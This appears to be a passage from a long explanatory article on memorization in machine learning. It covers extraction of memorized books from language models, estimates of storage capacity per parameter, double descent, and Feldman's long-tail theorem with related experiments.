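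The team tried to extract eleven books still in copyright and recovered 10% or less of the book in most experiments. They had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, so they would probably recover even less of an average book. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet they recovered at least 94% of each of four books, two of them in copyright.

### Which passages do models memorize?

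Repetition in the training data is the best-established cause of memorization. Popular books reach the training data through many quotations and copies, which may be why models memorize *Harry Potter* and not *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, on one of the books from Books3. They could extract only four small parts of it, all famous quotations that almost certainly appeared elsewhere in the model's training data, including verses from the King James Bible and a passage from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Repetition also makes a passage worth storing in terms of description length, because one stored copy shortens the description of every occurrence.

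Some passages seem to be exceptions, since models reproduce them after only a few exposures. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, describe a classification that Prashanth and co-authors proposed in 2024 for passages that pass the 32-token test:

- **Recitation:** the passage occurs more than five times in the training data, as a software license would.
- **Reconstruction:** the passage occurs at most five times, but it repeats a template or counts upward. One example is a block of drawing code with a line for each numbered arrow. A model can work out the next lines from the first few.
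- **Recollection:** the passage is neither frequent nor templated, so the model appears to have memorized it from a handful of copies.

Dentan and colleagues tested whether these categories correspond to different processes inside the model. When a language model processes a token, its attention weights determine how much it uses information from each earlier token. The team treated the attention weights for each passage as a stack of images, one per layer, and trained small image classifiers to identify the passage's category. If the categories involve different processes, the classifiers should distinguish them.

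Researchers compared 54 ways of dividing up the passages, using three Pythia models. They scored each division by its worst-recognized category, with a measure (F1) that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The 2024 classification scored 64.7%, and its worst-recognized category was recollection. The best division scored 89.0% and has three categories: passages the model has not memorized, passages it can largely guess from the prompt, and passages it recalls. Three categories are easier to tell apart than four, but the best division still scores higher after a correction for chance, at 84% against 53% for the 2024 classification.

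Some passages classified as recollected look like guesses. One is a list of file paths that all start the same way, which the 2024 rules for templates missed. Dentan and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that most passages apparently memorized from a few copies had near-duplicates in the data or followed a template. Random strings, which have neither, must occur at least a few dozen times before a model memorizes them.

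From this they conclude that memorization from a few exposures may be an illusion. The attention weights alone don't establish that. The classifiers still put two thirds of the recollected passages in the right category, when chance would give a quarter. Even if they had failed completely, that would show only that models process rare and frequent passages in similar ways, and a model could store both. The new division also scores high partly because it counts a passage as guessed when the continuation overlaps heavily with the prompt, and such overlap leaves a visible pattern in the attention weights. The search for near-duplicates is stronger evidence against memorization from a few exposures, because it checks what the model read.

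### Does reproducing a passage prove that the model stored it?

A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data, so repeating it doesn't count as extraction. It can be harder to tell when other prompts make a model output text it hasn't memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The method's success is therefore not evidence that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though the model may well have done so.

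Long exact matches from ordinary prompts are strong evidence of memorization, since models very rarely produce them for text they haven't seen. But a match doesn't show that the model needed that particular passage to produce the text. Measuring counterfactual memorization, which compares models trained with and without the passage, can show whether it did, but this takes a lot of compute because each passage requires new models.

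Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheaper test that needs only the original model. A model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because it has stored that sentence, or because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name. To separate the two, the test imposes two conditions on a prompt p and continuation s:

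P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the continuation to be likely enough to extract, and the second requires it to be much more likely after its own prompt than after other prompts. The team estimates P(s) by averaging the probability of s over 5,000 random prompts from the training data. They set n separately for each model, using continuations they know are easy to predict.

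In the largest Llama and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. The 90% figure is for four-token names, many of them countries or well-known politicians. About 40% of the 50-token continuations they tested from passages that occur only once in the training data also failed. The share that passed generally fell as models grew, which they take as a sign that larger models reproduce more text by generalizing.

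The researchers' evidence for this reading is limited. To check the test against counterfactual memorization, they retrained a small model 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is high enough to rank passages roughly but not to estimate what share of them a model has memorized.

The test also makes errors in both directions. "United States of America" would tend to fail because it is likely after many prompts, yet a model must have stored the phrase to produce it. The failure shows that the model doesn't depend on one particular sentence to produce the phrase. The continuation "14, 15, 16" would pass because it is very unlikely after a random prompt but almost certain after "11, 12, 13", although a model that can count has no need to store it. The test filters out continuations that are common everywhere, but not those that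 a model can work out from the prompt, such as the templated code in the reconstruction category. Counterfactual memorization handles the counting example correctly, since a model trained without that passage would still continue the sequence.

Extraction can also miss text that a model has memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues estimated that they could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* from Llama 3.1 70B with up to 100,000 attempts per passage. They then compared the model's probabilities for the book with those for a later novel by the same author, which could not have been in the training data. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had higher probabilities than any passage in the later novel, after the team removed quotations from older texts. By this measure, the model had memorized those passages, but the least likely of them would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract.

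## How many bits of training data can a model store?

Extraction tests count passages and can miss text that a model has stored but almost never outputs. Morris and colleagues instead measured a model's capacity, the largest number of bits about its training data that it can hold. They trained language models on random text until the models could store no more.

### Filling a model with random text

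No part of a random text helps to predict the rest, so a model that predicts such text better than chance must have stored it. Morris and colleagues built each dataset from N sequences of S tokens, drawing every token at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. The measurement has four steps.

1. Compute the information in the dataset, which is H = N × S × log₂ V bits. The usual settings were S = 64 and V = 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704.
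2. Train a model on the dataset and add up the code length of the data under the trained model, at −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p.
3. Subtract the code length from H. The difference is the number of bits the model has memorized. A model that guesses uniformly scores zero, and a model that predicts every token with certainty scores H.
4. Repeat with larger datasets. The score at first equals H, then levels off. Its maximum is the model's capacity.

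The models used the GPT-2 architecture, with one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (weights). Capacity grew roughly in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters memorized at most 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 complete sequences of 704 bits each. Given twenty times as many sequences, such a model would still store about 25 million bits, an average of 35 bits per sequence. When the team changed the sequence length or the vocabulary, the 3.6 figure still predicted how much a model would memorize to within 2% on average.

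These models stored each parameter as a 16-bit number. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the bits in a parameter hold no training data.

The estimate is a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. How much a model memorizes also depends on how long it trains. Each run lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so a model given 8 million sequences trained on each one only about 256 times. It memorized little more than half as many bits as it did from smaller datasets, and the team expected the total to rise with more training.

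### Why other estimates are lower

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, then trained models on short biographies. With N people, their estimate for a model with P parameters is

bits per parameter = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

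Here N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of the six attributes, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's average losses on names and attributes. If the model predicts the attributes perfectly, p₂ is zero and each person contributes log₂ S₀, or 47.6 bits, plus a few bits for the name. The formula counts only the facts, not the wording of the sentences.

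Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters reached 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations of each fact, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the facts about roughly 3.8 million of these people. With only 100 presentations per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Models also stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 presentations when seven eighths of the training tokens were junk. Capacity measured on clean data therefore probably overstates how many facts a model retains from the web.

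Longer training doesn't seem to close the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could answer every question about a set of random facts. They presented each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned the training settings extensively. For datasets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the smallest models held 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Some of the difference may be due to their stricter criterion, since Morris and colleagues also count the bits saved on tokens that a model predicts only partly.

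In the experiments by Basareh and colleagues, storage levels off at about 2 bits per parameter when the parameter count includes the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. Every new person or place was a new token, and at the largest dataset the table contained 99% of all parameters. Basareh and colleagues also report that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This seems to imply that each parameter stores more and more, but the parameter count in that comparison leaves out the embedding table.

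An older result gives the same figure for the perceptron, a single-layer network that produces a yes-or-no output from a weighted sum of its inputs. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* credits Cover (1965) and Gardner (1988) with showing that a large perceptron can store two random patterns per weight. Each pattern has a yes-or-no label worth one bit, so the capacity is 2 bits per weight, even if the weights can have unlimited digits. If the patterns come in identical pairs, the perceptron can store four per weight, but the capacity is still 2 bits per weight because the second pattern of each pair adds no information.

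The agreement with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, may be a coincidence, because the perceptron limit applies to the best possible weights, while the transformer figures measure what training achieved. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can store N facts with only about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Since N yes-or-no facts contain N bits, each parameter would have to hold about √N bits, and so would need more digits as N grows. Trained transformers store far fewer bits per parameter than this.

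*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports the lowest estimate, 0.785 bits per parameter. Its transformers had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Each example had four random tokens and one random label of 6.8 bits, so the model had to tell many inputs apart to store little information about each. Training also used strong weight decay and dropout, which discourage memorization. Song and Ye note that these models achieved this figure but that it is not an upper limit.

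Capacity per parameter thus depends on the data, the training and how the bits are counted. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 paper that estimates the size of closed models from the facts they store, treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as plausible. That range alone makes any such size estimate uncertain by a factor of two.

### Memorized text and shared patterns

On real text, Morris and colleagues count only the bits that a trained model saves beyond a general reference model. They call this unintended memorization. For a passage x it is

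log₂ max(p_trained(x), p_ref(x)) − log₂ p_ref(x)

Suppose encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model. If it takes 150 bits with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 50 bits. If it takes 230 bits with the trained model, the memorization score is zero, because the reference model alone gives the shorter code.

The team trained models on 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, after removing duplicates. They measured memorization against a reference model, either one of the same size trained on the whole collection or the best model available, which could be much larger. Measured against the best model, unintended memorization increased with the amount of training text until it approached the models' capacity, then fell. Morris and colleagues conclude that the models replaced details of single passages with patterns that are useful for many.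 The weights may hold just as much information after the fall, because patterns that the reference model has also learned don't count as memorized.

The result depends on which reference model is used. If the reference is weak, ordinary knowledge of English can look like memorization. A strong reference can hide memorization, especially here, because it was trained on the same passages as the smaller model and may have memorized some of them too.

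Extraction rates, which don't depend on a reference, also fell as the data grew. With very small training sets, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With the largest sets, they completed training passages at almost exactly the same rate as unseen passages, so on average the successful extractions reflected generalization. This does not contradict the extraction of whole books, because the web text used for commercial models contains many repeated passages.

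A model can also memorize a few passages much more heavily than average. In a model with 20 million parameters that had trained on more text than it could store, the passages with the rarest words tended to be the most memorized. Of the 20 most memorized passages, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which were rare in the mostly English training data. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Duplicates had been removed from the data, so repetition can't explain this. Patterns from English are little help in predicting Japanese, so storing a Japanese passage could improve the model's predictions more than storing an English one.

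### Double descent

Capacity also helps explain double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again as models grow. Classical statistics predicts only a U-shaped curve, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent and showed that it often occurs, with test error peaking at the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit every training example.

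One experiment fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a weighted sum of random features, which works like a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. With many more features, it predicted better than any model with fewer than 10,000.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to how their procedure chooses among solutions. At the threshold, only one set of weights fits the data, however contorted the resulting function is. With more features, many sets fit, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm. When they fit a curve to ten points, its norm was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with more features was visibly smoother. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, published in 2025, adds that larger models beyond the peak can also be easier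 to compress.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same peak in modern networks. They define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. Test error tends to peak when this number is close to the size of the training set. A peak can also appear as training continues, because longer training lets a network fit more examples. Adding data can raise test error if it brings the size of the training set closer to the number of examples the procedure can fit. For example, some translation models did worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000.

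The peak in test error was highest when some labels were wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network barely able to fit its data has to distort its whole function to fit the wrong labels. A larger network can fit them and still predict well elsewhere, in effect storing exceptions alongside a rule.

Morris and colleagues kept the model fixed and added data, measuring both the model's capacity and the size of the dataset in bits. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that when a model can no longer store passages individually, it has to share information between them, which makes it generalize.

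This explanation can account for only one side of the peak. In experiments by Belkin's and Nakkiran's teams, test error also fell as models grew far beyond the size needed to fit the data. Those models had more than enough capacity, so a lack of it could not have forced them to share information between training examples. Capacity predicts where the peak will be, but the improvement in larger models needs another explanation, such as a preference for smoother functions.

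Capacity also doesn't fully explain the peak itself. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. Near the peak, the average network made confident, arbitrary guesses and needed 12.5 bits to encode the label of a new image, compared with 3.3 bits for uniform guessing. Cheng and Spiegel then used a training method that adds random noise to the weights to sample many plausible networks instead of settling on one. The average of these networks' predictions needed 3.3 bits and showed no clear peak at any size. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on a single arbitrary solution. However, averaging may not explain all of the improvement, because the average of 16 ordinarily trained networks still got worse towards the peak.

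*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that common practices such as stopping training early may prevent it. Another likely reason is that large language models train on so much text that they never come near the threshold.

### What could an 8-billion-parameter model hold?

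Morris and colleagues give the example of a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 bits = 28.8 × 10⁹ bits = 3.6 gigabytes

This is about 1/2,000 of the size of the training text. The 7-terabyte figure for the text amounts to less than four bits per token, which is closer to its size after good compression than to its raw size. The comparison is fair because a model would also store text in compressed form.

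Applying the 3.6 figure to this model is an extrapolation, because the largest models in the capacity experiments were 400 times smaller. The team did test it indirectly on larger models. They used capacity and dataset size to predict how well an observer could tell, from a model's loss on a passage, whether the passage was in its training data. On a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 is perfect, the predictions were within 4 points of the measured scores for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and within 10 for one with 124 million.

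The model can't contain a copy of most of its training data, however the data is encoded and whatever the exact capacity per weight. Even at 32 bits per weight, the whole model takes up only 32 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the size of the text.

The model's predictions on typical text also can't come from memorizing individual passages. Morris and colleagues prove that the memorized bits, summed over all passages, can't exceed the information in the weights. If the weights hold 28.8 billion bits, that is about 0.002 bits for each of the 15 trillion training tokens. Encoding a token by guessing uniformly from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would take 17 bits, while good language models need only a few. Nearly all of that reduction must come from patterns that many passages share, including text that repeats word for word.

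A model still has room for a great deal of verbatim text. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens, and a model that knows English but not the novel needs three bits to store each token. The novel then takes 300,000 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of the capacity, so 1% of the capacity could hold nearly a thousand novels. A model can therefore recite some books in full even though it has memorized only a tiny share of its training data. It may also have room for most textbook facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate, very roughly, that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

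Limited capacity may push large language models towards general patterns, but it can't be the only reason that networks learn rules. The image classifiers that fitted 50,000 random labels had room to store every true label, yet when trained on the true labels they learned rules that worked on new images. Song and Ye likewise found small transformers that had enough capacity to store all their training answers but generalized without memorizing them first.

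## Why would low error require memorizing rare examples?

Spare capacity allows a network to memorize, but Feldman's theorem explains why memorizing can reduce its error on new data. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning that many rare kinds of examples together make up a sizeable share of the data. On such datasets, a learner that doesn't memorize the rare examples in its training set will make avoidable mistakes on new data.

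### What a single example can't reveal

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many kinds, or subpopulations. Photos labeled "bird", for instance, include many species, some in close-up and some against the sky. All members of a kind have the same label. The learner isn't given the frequency of each kind, and it may be unable to predict a kind's label until it has trained on a member.

In one of Feldman's examples, worked out here for a sample of 1,000 photos, half of all photos come from 500 fairly common kinds, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of supplying any given photo. The other half come from 500,000 very rare kinds, each with a one in a million chance. The sample will contain about 684 singletons, photos that are the only ones of their kind in the sample, with about 184 from the common kinds and 500 from the very rare ones.

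Memorizing a singleton's label gives the right answer for one future photo in 1,000 if its kind is common, but only one in a million if its kind is very rare. A learner that could tell the two apart would store the labels of the 184 common singletons and skip the 500 very rare ones, losing almost no accuracy. But each of the 684 kinds has appeared exactly once, so the learner can't tell from the sample which are common, and it has to store all 684 labels to get the benefit of the 184. If it would otherwise get all 684 kinds wrong, this lowers its error by about 18 percentage points.

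### The theorem

For examples that appear once, the theorem states that

error of A ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons that A's model gets wrong

- The error of A is the expected error of the training procedure A on new data. Feldman averages it over training sets and over problems, with random frequencies and random labels for the kinds.
- The lowest achievable error is what the best possible procedure would reach with the same number of examples, n. It is above zero because some kinds are missing from the sample.
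- The singletons that count are those in the training set to which the trained model gives a label other than the recorded one.
- τ₁ (tau-one) is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the example with 1,000 photos it is (184 × 1/1,000 + 500 × 1/1,000,000) / 684, or about 0.27/n.

The general formula is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once in n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula averages α over all kinds, using these probabilities as weights, and the factor n cancels.

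The proof splits the expected error into a part from kinds that the learner has seen and a part from kinds that it hasn't. Labels carry no information about frequencies in this model, so each wrong answer about a kind seen once adds τ₁ to the expected error. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appear twice or more. The best procedure repeats the recorded label for every kind in the sample and makes the most probable guess for the rest. No other procedure can do better on the unseen kinds. The best procedure fits every example regardless of how long the tail is.

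Feldman points out that a learner that used a classical error bound to decide how much to memorize would store no singletons. Such a bound must hold however common each kind of example is, including when every singleton belongs to a very rare kind, and in that case memorizing singletons gains nothing.

### How much error is at stake?

In a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long-tailed data, the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. Feldman's main numerical example has 50,000 kinds, 50,000 training examples and ten equally common classes.

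1. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are singletons.
2. τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A kind seen once will thus turn up 0.47 times, on average, in the next 50,000 examples. For the rarest kind the figure is only 0.09.
3. A model that got every singleton wrong would have an excess error of 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or about 8%.

Feldman gives the excess as about 7% rather than 8%, which is consistent with a learner that guesses among the ten classes. Such a learner gets a tenth of the singletons right by chance, and 0.9 × 8% is 7.2%. With two classes it would get half of them right, and Feldman's figure for that case is 4%.

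The lowest achievable error is also high, at about 15%, because roughly 17% of new examples belong to kinds missing from the training set, and even the best procedure guesses wrong on nine tenths of those. A learner that does not memorize singletons has an error of about 22%.

### Wrong labels and photos that never repeat

The theorem extends to data with some wrong labels. Not fitting a singleton then increases the error by τ₁ times a margin. The margin is the probability that the recorded label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If annotators pick a random class for 20% of examples and the other data give no evidence about the correct label, the margin is 0.8. The learner should then memorize every singleton's label, even though nearly a fifth of those labels are wrong, because it can't tell which ones.

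A network doesn't need to memorize individual labels when a kind of image has many examples. If one tabby among thousands is mislabeled "dog", the network can learn the correct label from the other tabbies. Memorizing the wrong label can also do harm if the network then mislabels similar cats.

Another extension covers data such as photos, which almost never repeat exactly. Storing a photo's label lowers the error only if it changes the model's answers on other photos. A network altered to give wrong answers only on its exact training images would have almost the same error on new images. Feldman therefore assumes coupling, where a model's answer on a training example resembles its answers on other members of the same kind. If the two distributions of answers differ by at most 1 − λ₁, each unfitted singleton adds at least λ₁τ₁ to the error.

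A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has perfect coupling (λ₁ = 1) when each kind forms a tight cluster far from the others. Feldman also proved that certain linear classifiers have strong coupling on very high-dimensional data. For deep networks, the argument is only that coupling is likely, because their last layers behave somewhat like both of these methods.

### When is memorization useless?

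Memorizing singletons is worthwhile only if a substantial part of the data comes from kinds with a frequency near 1/n. Suppose the 500 common kinds in the example with 1,000 photos were instead 50 kinds, each with a chance of 1 in 100. Each would appear about ten times, so practically all singletons would belong to the very rare kinds. There would be roughly 500 of them, but memorizing them all would lower the error by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

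The benefit also depends on how well the sample covers the kinds. Feldman calculated how much error is added by capping every label memorization score at 0.5, as strong regularization or a privacy guarantee might. The examples again use Zipf frequencies and ten classes.

| Kinds | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
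| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |

If a dataset combines a group that has 50,000 examples with an equally varied group that has 10,000, a uniform limit on memorization lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group as for the larger one. Such a limit can therefore be unfair to people whom the data represent poorly.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that accounts of the long tail don't distinguish between rare classes, unusual but valid examples within a class, and errors. They want training methods that keep the unusual examples and suppress the errors. The distinction matters for fairness and privacy, but Feldman's argument implies that a learner can't tell whether a single example is unusual or an error without more information, such as more data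 of the same kind or an independent check of the label.

### Does a simple model fail on rare clusters?

Feldman's theorem gives a lower limit on error but doesn't show that any practical classifier gets close to it. In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) analyzed a case in which they could calculate the error of two specific classifiers. Movie reviews motivated the case. Most negative reviews use negative phrases, but a few are full of praise words and become negative only at the end.

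In their model, each class consists of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters whose centers lie on one line. Typical negative reviews lie around −μ, positive reviews around μ, and atypical negative ones around 3μ. A fraction p of the negative reviews are typical. A linear classifier can place only one boundary across the line, so it gets nearly all the atypical reviews wrong. Its error stays near (1 − p)/2, which is 5% when p is 0.9, however far apart the clusters are. A classifier that fits a separate Gaussian to each cluster can get arbitrarily close to zero error, given enough data and distance between clusters.

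Bolatov and colleagues present this as confirmation of Feldman's theory, but their analysis shows only that a model needs enough flexibility to represent rare kinds, which is a precondition for memorizing singletons. In their standard simulation, about 350 of the 7,000 training examples belong to the atypical cluster. Removing one of them from training would hardly change the classifier's answer on that example, so its label memorization score would be close to zero. The better classifier has learned a third cluster, which is an ordinary general pattern. Bolatov and colleagues say that this classifier is only as complex as the data require, and that the linear one underfits.

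### Why would a model need irrelevant details?

Feldman's theorem is about memorizing labels, and a label chosen from ten possibilities takes only 3.3 bits to store, far less than a photo or a paragraph. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved a stronger result in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* On two artificial tasks, any learner with nearly optimal error must encode a large part of the information in many of its training examples, including details that are useless for prediction.

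One of the tasks imitates language modeling. It has n equally common kinds of example, each with a hidden reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the number of its kind and the start of that kind's string, cut off at a random point, with some bits randomly flipped. The label is the next bit, which may also be flipped. With n training examples, about 37% are singletons.

The proof treats learning as a game between two players. Alice sees one training example, a noisy copy of a string, and sends Bob a message, which represents the trained model. Bob receives the opening of another noisy copy of the same string and must predict the next bit. The opening can be any length, so Alice can't know which bit he will need. If he does almost as well as possible, her message must contain almost every bit of her example. She has only one copy and can't tell which bits the noise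 flipped, so the message preserves those too. A learner that is nearly optimal on the whole task must play this game well for most singletons, so the total information its model must hold about their examples grows with the number of singletons.

Brown and colleagues count only what the model would reveal to an observer who already knew all the reference strings. In this task, this is mostly information about which bits were flipped, which doesn't help prediction. Suppose n and d are both 1,000 and each bit has a 10% chance of being flipped. The 368 or so singletons have about 500 bits each, and recording whether each bit was flipped takes 0.47 bits of information, for a total of roughly 86,000 bits. As a learner's error approaches the optimum, the bound approaches this total minus a correction of at most 10,000 bits.

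The bound weakens quickly as a learner's error rises above the optimum. In the same example, the main term falls to about 73,000 bits when the error is 0.1 percentage points above the optimum. At one point above, it is only about 9,000 bits, and the correction can cancel that. Such a learner might still memorize a lot in practice, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

In the other task, each example is a list of d yes-or-no features, and the learner has to name the cluster it came from. Each cluster fixes the values of a small, random set of features, and coin flips determine the rest. A single example doesn't show which features are fixed, so the learner has to store most of the example's features. For this task, Brown and colleagues proved that a model must encode a constant fraction of the information in the singletons, and they conjecture that it must encode nearly all of it.

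A much shorter accurate model exists for this task: a list of a few fixed features for each cluster. Because those features never vary within a cluster, a learner could find them from about log d examples of it, but not from one. A model can therefore be large because the learner had too little data, even if it used that data as well as possible. This does not settle whether the stored details also belong in the shortest description of the training set.

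These results concern how much information a model contains and don't guarantee that anyone can extract it. But when Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on synthetic data from the cluster task, their attacks recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

### How the need falls with more data

Brown and colleagues' bounds depend on kinds that appear only once. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) analyzes the case where a learner has several examples of a cluster and must decide whether a new point belongs to that cluster or to a background distribution. The paper's measure, excess memorization, is the information the model contains about its training examples beyond what it contains about the cluster.

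Their argument has three steps.

1. A new example from the cluster is only weakly related to the training examples. Anything computed from the training data therefore contains at most a small fraction ρ as much information about the new example as about the training data.
2. To classify new examples well, the model needs at least some fixed amount of information about them, say c bits.
3. The model must therefore contain at least c/ρ bits about its training data.

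In the simplest task, each example consists of d measurements scattered around the cluster's center. The correlation between two members of the cluster is about 1/√d for each measurement, and ρ is its square, 1/d. With one training example, the model needs on the order of d bits. Averaging n examples cancels some of the scatter and raises ρ to about n/d, so the model needs only about d/n bits. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

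| Task | Excess memorization needed with n examples of a cluster |
|---|---|
| Measurements scattered around a center | d/n |
| Yes-or-no features, each slightly correlated with a center | d/n up to about √d examples, then almost none beyond √d · log d |
| Fixed features among coin flips, as in Brown and colleagues | d/4ⁿ while n is small compared with log d |

Simple procedures come close to these limits. For the scattered measurements, one can average the examples and keep only about d/n coordinates. This is known to be nearly optimal for up to about √d examples, but how much memorization is needed beyond that is an open question.

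The need for memorization therefore doesn't vanish as soon as singletons do. With 1,000 equally common clusters and 7,000 examples, hardly any cluster appears just once, so the bound of Brown and colleagues guarantees almost no memorization. The new bound for scattered measurements still requires about a seventh as much information per cluster as it does when each cluster has one example. Label memorization scores would miss this, because removing one of a cluster's seven examples would rarely change the model's answer on it, even though the model may still contain details of all seven.

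### Do the assumptions hold for real data?

Fitting a singleton requires memorization only if the learner couldn't have predicted its label from the other examples. The network that produced "slung" without having seen "sling" didn't need a stored entry for it. If a learner in the Zipf example could predict 80% of the singletons' labels from other examples, not memorizing the rest would raise its error by at most 1.6 percentage points instead of 7.

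A label can be unpredictable because no pattern connects it to the others, or because the learner can't find the pattern. Feldman notes that a pseudorandom function can be computed by a short program, but its output looks random to any efficient procedure, so a practical learner would have to memorize its labels just as it would truly random ones. A learner may therefore need to memorize labels even when a simple rule generates them.

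Which kinds of example are rare also depends on the learner. Feldman remarks that subpopulations needn't match human categories and come from the representation the learning procedure uses. If better features, perhaps learned from other data, place an unusual photo of a bird close to many ordinary ones, the photo is effectively no longer a singleton. The theorem therefore doesn't fix how much memorization a dataset requires, and how much real networks gain from memorizing their rare examples has to be measured by experiment.

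Feldman's results and those of Brown and colleagues also average over many possible problems, because a learner that happened to have the right answers built in could do well on one particular problem without memorizing anything. Averaging this way is a mild assumption for a network that starts from random weights. Brown and colleagues also assume that kinds are independent of one another, which is a much stronger assumption, since what a model learns from one text usually helps with others. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this independence, provided that examples mix useful and useless details and the learner can't tell which is which.

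Their strongest result can't describe large language models trained on typical web text. Under that result, nearly optimal error requires storing most of the information in a sizeable share of the examples, and these models have room for only a tiny part of that information. Either the examples that must be stored this way make up very little of the text, or the models' error is well above the lowest that their training data would allow.

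## Does memorizing rare examples help real networks?

Feldman's long-tail theorem describes an idealized dataset made up of distinct kinds of examples. Real photos aren't sorted into such kinds, so testing the idea on them requires finding which training images a network has memorized and which new images it classifies correctly as a result. Feldman and Zhang did this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) by training thousands of networks on different subsets of the same datasets.

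### Leaving out many images at once

The obvious way to compute a label memorization score is to remove one image and retrain many times. For a dataset of 50,000 images, this would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, using 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). About 1,400 of the ImageNet networks therefore trained on any given image and about 600 did not, which gives two estimates:

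- **Memorization of training image i:** the share of networks trained on i that give it its recorded label, minus the share among networks not trained on i.
- **Influence of training image i on test image j:** the same difference, but for correct answers on j.

The same networks provide the scores for every image and every pair, because the other images are included or left out at random and their effects average out. The scores describe training on 70% of the data and are probably somewhat higher than they would be for the full dataset, since a smaller sample contains fewer similar images.

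About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 36% of the 50,000 images (18,099) scored above 0.25. Images with scores near zero looked typical of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled.

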